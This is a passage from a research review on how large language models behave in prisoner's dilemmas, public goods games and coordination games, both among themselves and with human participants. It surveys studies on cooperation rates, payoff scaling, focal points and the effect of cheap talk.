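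The games may explain part of the difference. A sealed-bid auction or matching pennies has a standard solution that any competent player can find. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, backward induction rules out cooperation, but a player who expects the partner to reciprocate may cooperate for nine rounds, so equally capable players can behave very differently. A small spread also does not mean that every model coordinates well. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag in the stag hunt.

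### What models do in the last round

Affonso reports that people still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the tenth and final round, when nobody can punish a defector. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56% to 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to 0%. GPT-5 nano stayed below 3% throughout.

Gemini's drop is strong evidence that it takes the end of the game into account. Affonso interprets the Claude models' play as cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction to cooperation. These averages also combine results against very different opponents. A model that cooperates with anyone who has cooperated so far would defect in round ten against a program that always defects, and cooperate against one that always cooperates. The 57% may therefore depend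 as much on the mix of opponents as on the models.

Two findings about Anthropic's models seem to conflict. In *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in one-round games, but the Opus models often cooperated in a last round, when there was equally little to gain from it. The difference may come from the models themselves, the nine rounds of shared history, or the instruction to maximise points. Nobody has yet run the same model with and without that instruction in both kinds of game.

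### The tournaments behind the headlines

Press reports in 2025 described Google's Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as "catastrophically" cooperative. These reports drew on *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint by researchers at Oxford and King's College London. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt stated how likely the game was to continue after each round.

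Gemini punished defections, took advantage of cooperative partners and defected more when the game was likely to end soon. It mentioned the number of rounds left in 94% of its explanations, compared with 76% for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models became more forgiving towards the end, when forgiveness could no longer benefit them. Anthropic's model, Claude, forgave most readily. In a final elimination tournament, Gemini came first, Claude a close second and OpenAI's models last.

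"Catastrophic" here refers to points lost in a tournament. In longer games, OpenAI's models gained some advantage from being generous, because Gemini's occasional defections provoked lasting retaliation.

Affonso's figures for older models fit this picture, with GPT-4o mini at 50% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 8%. A generation or two later, the order had reversed, with Gemini 3 Flash at 57% and GPT-5 mini at 6%, so a label such as "the cooperative chatbot" can go out of date within a year. Only Gemini's sensitivity to the end of the game has a clear parallel in the newer data.

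### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to reason before answering cooperate less. They adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006. Seven LLM agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to the agent who contributed it and 1.6 to the group as a whole.

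Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. In one, members got another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each reward or punishment cost 1 token. A reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a punishment took away 3. The prompt did not suggest a goal.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – |
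| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The models from o3-mini down are all reasoning models, and they all contributed less than the four conventional models. Three of the conventional models also contributed much less than people did. o1-preview gave 9 tokens on average but rarely gave close to that amount. It free rode in 51% of cases and gave at least 15 tokens in another 44%.

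Within o3-mini, however, the average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the reasoning setting went from low to high. Earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 that agents in the punishing group would each get if nobody contributed or sanctioned anyone. Punishment probably explains the drop, because every token spent on it destroys four. At the high setting, o3-mini punished nearly as often as it rewarded. The conventional models mostly used rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

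The two groups of models also differed in more than reasoning, since all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and were trained differently. Switching reasoning on and off in one model isolates its effect better. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its "thinking" version 26.5%. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning, and so did the non-reasoning Qwen model.

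Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for the claim that stronger reasoners cooperate less, but they themselves report that recent models defect whether or not they reason first. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusions of such reasoning without writing out the steps.

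### When the rules make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways to see whether the models would stop defecting. Their prisoner's dilemma shows how each change works.

After each round, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8. By the grim-trigger calculation for indefinitely repeated games, cooperation can be worthwhile when this probability is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

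**Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see each new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

**Mediation.** Each player can let a mediator, whose plan is public, choose for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than the alternatives. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2, while defecting on one's own earns 1.

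Players can agree in advance on a contract that sets payments between them. Suppose a lone defector has to pay the partner 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1, so cooperation is the dominant choice.

The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, if repeated play is likely enough to continue. Universal defection remains an equilibrium. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, again scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

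| | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. In the unchanged games, this drives out GPT-4o, whose occasional cooperation others exploit. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes models that defect when they shouldn't, so cooperation becomes nearly universal. The simulation only changes the share of users each tested model has, so it doesn't show how a single model would learn.

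Models can earn unequal payoffs even when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

Reputation worked worst, partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. The closest experiment with people, by Dufwenberg and colleagues in 2001, suggests that people are more generous when kindness is returned through third parties than when it is returned directly.

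These results change what the one-shot defections mean. The same models, still instructed to maximise their own points, mostly cooperated once cooperation served that goal. The reasons they gave, which another LLM sorted into categories, usually concerned their own payoff and equilibrium play.

### Payoff size, personas and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change which choice is better, so a player who cares only about points should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models in 10,000 ten-round games. Each model played against a copy of itself. The prompt described a police interrogation and stated the payoffs as penalties, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

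| | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models played differently when the size of the penalties changed, but not all in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. Someone who tested Grok at only one scale could have called it one of the least or one of the most cooperative models, depending on the scale.

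Each prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The difference was 91 percentage points for Qwen. Qwen and Grok showed the same pattern at larger scales.

Han, Huynh and colleagues say they can't establish the cause from their data, but a simple misreading would produce this pattern. In their game, two players who both choose option A get a penalty of 6 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If only one chooses A, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. B is the cooperative choice. A model that mistakes the penalties for rewards sees a prisoner's dilemma with the roles swapped: B earns more whatever the partner does, but both players do better if both choose A. A cooperative model would then pick A, and a selfish one would pick B, which the researchers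 count as cooperation, so some of the high cooperation rates could come from models that were trying to defect.

The prompts in Arabic and Chinese make such a mistake more likely, because they list penalties and then ask the model to maximise its reward. The researchers took these prompts unchanged from an existing set and treat the five language versions as five different prompts. Within each model, the effect of payoff size differed by a factor of about two between languages, and no language made all the models more cooperative. Because the wording also differs between versions, these differences can't be attributed to language or culture alone.

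### A partner described as similar

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two players were. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a score of 80%, and never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score. Each rate comes from only ten answers.

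The models' written reasoning shows how a selfish player can arrive at cooperation. Take the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and let s be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. If the partner otherwise defects, cooperating earns 8s on average and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better when

8s ≥ 5, or s ≥ 0.625.

If the partner otherwise does the opposite, defecting earns 5s + 10(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 10/13, or about 0.77. Most models that calculated this way made the first assumption.

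This reasoning, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Under causal decision theory, a player should defect even at 100%, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the partner to do so. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. Arguments about the welfare of both players remained rare in all the models, so even complete cooperation at high scores is weak evidence of goodwill.

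Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In further tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. People are presumably less similar to an LLM than another LLM is, so LLMs that cooperate because of similarity may not cooperate with people.

### What produces a cooperation rate

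A model may recognise a textbook game and repeat the standard answer, follow habits from its training as an assistant, or work out which choice serves its goal. All three processes can produce the same cooperation rate, and different models may use different ones.

Neutral labels such as J and F only partly prevent a model from recognising a game, because the payoffs are still visible. The rule changes in *CoopEval* are a stronger test of whether models rely on recognition. A model that had only memorised "defect in a prisoner's dilemma" would also have defected when a contract or mediator made that a mistake. Gemini and Claude scored about 0.86 with mediators, which Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tried with LLMs before. Recognition may still help, since the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of the four games.

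If a model recognizes a game or calculates its best move, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should not change how it plays. Grok's play changed a lot with the scale, which fits neither explanation, at least in a game about penalties. The last round also tests calculation. Gemini 3 Pro passed that test and the Claude Opus models did not, though they may have had some goal other than points.

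The influence of assistant training is harder to isolate. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared two Llama models with "abliterated" versions, which other developers had altered to weaken the effects of alignment training. Cooperation changed systematically, which suggests that such training affects play, although the alteration may have changed other abilities too.

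### From games between models to games with people

Model-only games could help predict how people would play in the same situation and how the model would play against people. The evidence on the first is mostly discouraging.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open models (models that anyone can download and run), they chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. On a regular grid, Llama 4 cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. In both groups, cooperation declined early and then levelled off. But cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, against 7 among the copies of Llama 4. Although the averages were similar, Llama 4 also responded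 differently from people to its neighbours' earlier choices.

Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, instructed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate people. People cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours than when their partners change at random, but GPT-4 cooperated more when partners changed. GPT-3.5 cooperated around 50% of the time in networks, regardless of the benefits of cooperation.

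Small open models can cooperate far more often than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five of them over 100 rounds. People in the original experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both cases, and Gemma 7B cooperated 93% and 88% of the time, respectively. Phi Mini was the exception, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% when partners changed.

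This is weak evidence of generosity. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition once. Their prompt told the models that they were human, asked for a single letter, and listed the cooperative option, blue, first. A model that always picked the first option would therefore get a perfect cooperation score. Akata and colleagues excluded small models that nearly always picked the first option.

How cooperatively a model plays may depend on whether the prompt says its partner is human. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues described the neighbours as human in their prompt, and they report that this substantially affected the models' behaviour. A cooperation rate from games in which the prompt mentions only "another player" may therefore not predict how the model will play against people.

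GPT-5.2 allows the closest comparison between how LLMs play with each other and how they play with people. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues paired it with other LLMs in repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.8, and Anwar and Georgalos used the same probability when they paired it with people. But how often a player who reciprocates cooperates depends on its partner, and the partners differed between the two studies.

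## Coordination games between people and LLMs

In a coordination game, both players may want to match and still fail, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, a pair can miss the best joint result because one player prefers to defect. A person who fully trusts an LLM's intentions still has to guess which option it will pick.

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict what a turn-taking partner would do next but did not take turns itself. When they made the model predict its partner's move before choosing, people coordinated with it more often. More recent studies show that LLMs match copies of themselves very easily, but some of the options that stand out to a model don't stand out to people.

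### What taking turns is worth

In the battle of the sexes, when both players choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. The table shows a player's average points per round with three strategies: always picking their own favourite (insisting), always picking their partner's favourite (conceding), and alternating between the two.

| | Partner insists | Partner takes turns | Partner concedes |
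|---|---|---|---|
| Player insists | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Player takes turns | 3.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Player concedes | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

Two players who alternate between football and ballet match every round if they start with the same event, and each averages 8.5 points. If they start with different events, they never match. When one player alternates and the other always chooses their preferred event, they match only every other round, so the player who never switches averages (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points and the one who alternates averages 3.5.

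Each player's best choice depends on what the other chooses, so goodwill is not enough to choose well. For example, if both players concede out of politeness, they both get nothing.

Players who can't form any expectation might choose at random. Let q be the chance that the partner picks the player's favourite. The player is indifferent between the two events when

10q = 7(1 − q), or q = 7/17.

If each player randomly picks their own favourite with a probability of 10/17, they match in 48% of rounds and average 4.1 points each. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but both players earn less than the 7 points per round that a player gets when they always match on the other's favourite. Earlier experiments that Akata and colleagues cite found that people often avoid this outcome by settling into taking turns.

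### GPT-4 against scripted partners

Akata and colleagues tested five models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-4, the older OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models played 1,224 games of ten rounds each, covering all the main families of games with two players and two options. GPT-4 earned 99% of the highest possible score in games with an obvious best choice for both players, 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family and 80% in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

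These scores make turn-taking look worse than it is. The highest possible score is calculated as if the partner always played to the model's advantage, which would give the model 10 points in every round of the battle of the sexes. Perfect turn-taking would therefore score only 85% of the maximum. The games against scripted partners show more clearly what GPT-4 did.

When GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma against the program that defects only in the first round, it cooperated once and then defected in every later round, as grim trigger would. GPT-4 scored 90 points and its partner scored 10. If GPT-4 had played tit-for-tat, each would have scored 74 points, which is 16 fewer for GPT-4 and 64 more for its partner.

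The result hardly changed when the researchers varied the option names, their order, the cover story or the length of the game. Joint cooperation stayed at 10% or less in all but two of the main prompt variations, both of which used coins instead of points or dollars. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected from the start, which earns 95 points. But it began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player could make mistakes, an idea they took from an experiment in which the same information had made people more forgiving.

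It is unclear whether newer models are more forgiving. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 4.5% of rounds right after the opponent defected, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%. He describes Claude as close to tit-for-tat and Gemini as holding grudges. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, and this measure does not isolate the later rounds in which tit-for-tat differs from grim trigger.

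In the battle of the sexes, the scripted partner alternated between the two events, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time. This happened with every version of the prompt. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other event, GPT-4 switched to always choosing that one.

GPT-4 also lost points here by sticking to its preferred option. It earned 50 points over ten rounds but would have earned 85 by following its partner's pattern. Sticking to that option might still work against a person, because someone who keeps getting nothing may give in and accept 7 points a round. The scripted partner could not give in, so these games can't show how well the same behaviour would do against people.

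### Predicting the partner before choosing

GPT-4 failed to take turns even though it had evidently noticed that its partner was alternating. To test whether it had missed the pattern, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move. As a player, it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards. When it was shown the same game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3.

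In each round, GPT-4 still received the rules and history, but the researchers now had it predict the other player's move and use that prediction to choose its own. They called this social chain-of-thought prompting, after a common technique in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

With this prompt, GPT-4 took turns from round 5. If it still chose its preferred option in each of the first four rounds, it would earn 71 points instead of 50, and its partner would earn 65 instead of 35.

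In the original version of the task, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, which gave it little opportunity to use what it could predict. A model that reasons before answering might make such a prediction without being asked, so prompting for one may matter less for current models.

Some later models still coordinate poorly without this help. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports repeated battle-of-the-sexes games between LLMs with assigned personalities and no human players. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to match. A high matching rate doesn't show that a pair took turns, since two players who always choose the same event match just as often.

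### When people played GPT-4

The first version of the study by Akata and colleagues, from May 2023, covered only games that models played against each other or against scripted strategies. For the version published in 2025, the researchers added an experiment with 195 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant had to pass a quiz on the rules and then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the battle of the sexes, in random order. They had 20 seconds for each choice.

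The researchers randomly assigned each participant to play both games with either ordinary GPT-4 or GPT-4 with the prediction prompt. The model began the second game with no history of the first. The table shows the prompt's estimated effects as regression coefficients, where positive values mean higher scores or more frequent success with the prompt.

| | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
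|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: participant's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | below 0.001 |
| Battle of the sexes: both chose the same event | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: participant's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 0.01 |

In the battle of the sexes, people matched the model's choice more often and earned more when it predicted their move before choosing its own. If ordinary GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option against people, as it had against the program, participants could earn at most 7 points a round, by giving in. With a partner willing to take turns, they could average 8.5. The gain may have been larger for people who refused to give in, since they earned nothing when both players held out for their favourites.

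In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but didn't measurably change participants' scores. Joint cooperation gives a participant 3 points more than joint defection but 2 points less than defecting on a partner who cooperates, so it doesn't always improve a participant's score. The confidence interval for the change in scores is also wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect.

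These results are good evidence that changing how an LLM chooses can help people coordinate with it. They can't show whether GPT-4 was as good a partner as a person, because no participants played each other. They also cover only one model, which is now several generations old.

### Participants who didn't know what they were facing

When participants guessed after each game what their partner had been, they were more likely to say a person if they had played GPT-4 with the prediction prompt. (The size of this effect is uncertain. Akata and colleagues give an estimate of 0.54 with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42, which doesn't contain the estimate. The interval is identical to the one for joint cooperation, so it may be a copying error.)

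Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, and both groups read the same instructions. They should therefore have started with similar beliefs about their partner, so any later difference must come from how the model played. The model's play could have affected the results in two ways. A model that follows a participant's pattern produces more matches even if the participant's behaviour doesn't change. It may also have seemed more human, which could have made participants more willing to cooperate or wait their turn.

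Participants guessed only after the game, so their guesses can't separate these two effects. Someone who had just taken turns smoothly with a partner might conclude that the partner was a person, so the belief could be a result of successful coordination rather than its cause. To test whether the belief mattered, the researchers could have told some participants from the start that they were playing GPT-4.

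Telling people that an LLM is choosing could well change the result. When Dvorak and colleagues told people that ChatGPT was choosing for the other participant, fewer of them hunted the stag or picked the most popular planet. In the battle of the sexes, participants who see their partner as a rigid program might not try to take turns, or might give in sooner because they expect it never to change. Giving in would produce more matches but leave them with the smaller payoff each time, so the matching rate alone would not show whether people had been treated fairly.

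### Options that stand out

Taking turns requires several rounds. Two players who meet only once and can't talk need a focal point, an option that stands out to both. If they chose at random among five equally good options, they would match one time in five.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of focal points, found that people who had to match each other's choice of heads or tails mostly chose heads. The names of the options matter in this game, although standard game theory treats them as irrelevant.

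An option can be focal because it comes to mind first, or because a player expects it to come to mind first for the other player. Players may also look for a rule that singles out one answer, such as picking the lowest number, even if few of them would otherwise have chosen it. These approaches help players coordinate only if both find the same option obvious, and an LLM learns what people find obvious from text, without sharing their surroundings or habits.

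### How easily copies of a model match

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared focal points in people and LLMs. In November 2025, they put 12 open-ended questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", to 301 people in the United States and 16 LLMs. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to give a different one. Participants earned $1 and could win another dollar. Each model answered every question 50 times in each of the three tasks.

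People had to match the answers of other people, and LLMs those of other LLMs, so no person was paired with a model. The researchers calculated the probability that two answers drawn at random from the same group would match. For example, if 70% of a group answered Paris and 30% answered London, that probability would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
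|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different LLMs | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model matched more than twice as often as people did, but much of this came from existing similarity. Copies gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match, and trying to match raised this by 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Agreement between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 89% to 79% when they tried to match, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed about 92% of the time in all three tasks.

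Some models adjusted their answers sensibly. When LLMs could name any positive number, only 5.8% of their answers were 1, but when they had to match another player, 78.8% were. They switched from their usual answers to one that another player could also be expected to choose.

Similarity becomes a disadvantage when players need different answers, as when two drivers try to avoid congestion by taking different roads. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for two people. The models could produce many other answers. When told to list up to 100 options and pick one at random, copies gave the same answer only 12% of the time.

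### How often a person and an LLM could match

Ballestero and colleagues do not report how often people's answers matched those of LLMs, but their figures set an upper limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, members of two groups can't agree more often than the square root of the product of the groups' own agreement rates. For people and LLMs that are trying to match, this gives

√(0.31 × 0.72) ≈ 0.47.

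On average, a person and an LLM drawn from these groups could match at most about 47% of the time, compared with 72% for two copies of the same model and 53% for two different models. The true rate could be much lower, because reaching that limit would require people and models to favour the same answers in similar proportions.

Much of the gap exists because people disagree with one another. Even an LLM that always gave the most popular human answer would match people at most √0.31, or 56%, of the time. These limits assume that people answer as they would with a human partner. If they know they are facing an LLM, they might try to guess what it would say, which could raise or lower the matching rate.

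In some trials, the researchers also told the models that the other player was "another person". The models' written reasoning then often referred to a human partner, but agreement between copies of the same model did not change significantly. This doesn't show whether the new answers were closer to people's, because the copies would still have agreed just as often if they had all switched from one popular answer to another.

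### Where models and people choose differently

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 LLMs with human results from a 2010 study. About 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham had answered multiple-choice questions, each trying to choose the same answer as a partner. Aharon and colleagues recruited no new participants, so the human results are a baseline and don't show how people respond to LLMs.

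Each score is an agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would therefore produce a score of 1, and with five options, a score of 5 means that everyone always matched. The main comparison used seven open models. In Amsterdam, these models matched one another about as well as people did or better, but in Nottingham, people did better.

Individual questions show why. When people tried to match on one of five prizes, the overwhelming majority chose winning money, and people scored 4.33. The models most often chose winning chocolate and scored 2.71. On a question about years, most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000 from a list that otherwise ran from 1978 to 1981. Many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. That rule works between two models that both think of it, but few people would think of it.

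Models can score about as high as people and still fail to match them. One question asked players to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida and scored 2.88. When the prompt recommended choosing the option most different from the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, and scored 2.86.

Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing mixed pairs by combining people's recorded answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When people and the model had both tried to match, people alone averaged 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. The combined groups averaged about 1.31 in both cities, which was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham.

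The size of this drop suggests that people and the model hardly matched at all. In a group made up half of people and half of model answers, a quarter of random pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two model answers, and half of one of each. The model's score with itself can't be much below 1. For Nottingham, the score of a mixed pair can therefore be at most about

2 × 1.31 − ½ × 2.18 − ½ × 1 = 1.03,

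which is roughly what random choice would produce. If the model matched itself better than chance, the mixed score must have been lower still. This calculation assumes that the researchers combined the two sets of answers in equal numbers.

But this prompt described GPT-oss-120B's partner as another LLM, so the model wasn't trying to match a person. Another version described the model and its human partner as both coming from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam. The drop then shrank to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from mentioning the city and how much from describing the partner as human.

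Local knowledge can also mislead a model. When the researchers combined the Nottingham prompt with a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. More reasoning did not generally improve coordination in these games. The model often wrote long justifications and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

This differs from the battle of the sexes, where an extra step of reasoning helped GPT-4. There, the model could use its partner's earlier moves to predict the next one. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so the model must already know what people find obvious.

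### Recorded human choices in a bargaining game

Aharon and colleagues also paired LLMs with recorded human choices in a game with conflicting interests. Two players occupy squares on a nine-by-nine board that contains several discs of different values. Each player decides, without consulting the other, who should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. For example, if both claim a disc worth 5 points, each loses 1 point.

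The human choices came from an earlier experiment with 93 students. Pairs of people earned an average of 51 points together over ten boards. When an LLM replaced one person in the pair, the average rose to about 61. The students had made their choices years before, without knowing that an LLM would play with them, so the result shows how well the model coordinated with ordinary human play but not how people treat a machine.

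The human players' scores depended heavily on the size of the model. When GPT-oss took one of the two roles without special instructions, the recorded human players averaged 19 points with the 20-billion-parameter version and 32 with the 120-billion-parameter version. Both versions of the model earned about 28 points.

A simple program that gave each disc to the player with the nearest square did better than the LLM, raising the pair's total to 66 or 76 points, depending on which player it replaced. Both players can see which square is nearest, which gives them a reason to agree on who gets each disc. People can find it easier to coordinate with a machine that reliably follows such a rule than with one that reasons at length about what they might choose.

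## Repeated play and conversation with an LLM partner

If the players in a coordination game could talk before choosing, they would usually match, because neither would gain by lying about their choice. Talk should help less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player can promise to cooperate and then defect. The benefit of talk falls between these two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Even a selfish player can do better by cooperating in that game, but only if the partner also intends to cooperate, and talking lets the player ask.

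Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, and in 84% when they had one chat before each game. In the first version of their study, from March 2026, they concluded that people don't come to trust the AI as they trust each other. The October 2026 version has almost twice as many participants, including pairs of people who played each other, and it no longer supports that conclusion.

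### Why an uncertain end makes cooperation worthwhile

In the GPT-5.2 experiment, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. A player in round nine could therefore expect to play five rounds on average, counting the current one, just like a player in round one. Because players never knew which round would be the last, they could not reason backwards from it.

Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets 0. Against a grim-trigger partner, steady cooperation earns 150 points on average and immediate defection earns 105. Cooperation earns at least as much as defection when the chance of another round is at least 35%.

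Tit-for-tat punishes defection less severely, but defecting against it still lowers a player's expected score. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 37 points and then, if there is another round, 0. Cooperating in both rounds earns 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54 points on average, which is 17 more.

These calculations assume that the player knows the partner's strategy. Suppose instead that the partner plays grim trigger with probability x and otherwise always defects. A player who also uses grim trigger earns 150 points against the first kind of partner and 0 + 4 × 17 = 68 against the second. A player who always defects earns 105 and 85. Starting with cooperation is therefore at least as good when

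150x + 68(1 − x) ≥ 105x + 85(1 − x),

which simplifies to x ≥ 17/62, or about 0.27. Economists call this number the basin of attraction of defection, because defecting is the better choice for anyone whose confidence in the partner is lower. A threshold of 27% isn't very demanding. In the surveys and one-shot experiments, about half of the Americans expected an AI to cooperate even when it had nothing to gain from cooperating.

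In the human data that Gao and Raffo used as a benchmark, people cooperated about twice as often when they played repeatedly with the same partner as when their partners changed.

### What non-binding messages can add

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they don't directly change the payoffs or bind the sender. In a repeated dilemma, a player who proposes cooperation may raise the partner's confidence above the 27% threshold. Once both players expect the other to reciprocate, neither gains by breaking the agreement. A promise may also matter to someone who dislikes breaking their word, even in a game played once. If players can talk again later, they can also explain a defection and agree to resume cooperating.

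People often cooperate much more with each other when they can talk. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 experiment by Andres in which chat before a repeated game raised cooperation by 48 or 57 percentage points, depending on what a lone cooperator earned. They also cite Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, which found no clear difference between talking only before the game and talking throughout. But Camera, Casari and Bigoni found in 2013 that structured promises didn't increase cooperation among strangers, even though the promises were binding.

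For conversation to help people cooperate with a machine partner, its messages have to reliably predict its moves, and people have to believe them. Bogliacino and colleagues' *Trust in times of AI* (2023) reports that AI-generated promises were more common than people's own but less believed, while overall trust remained similar.

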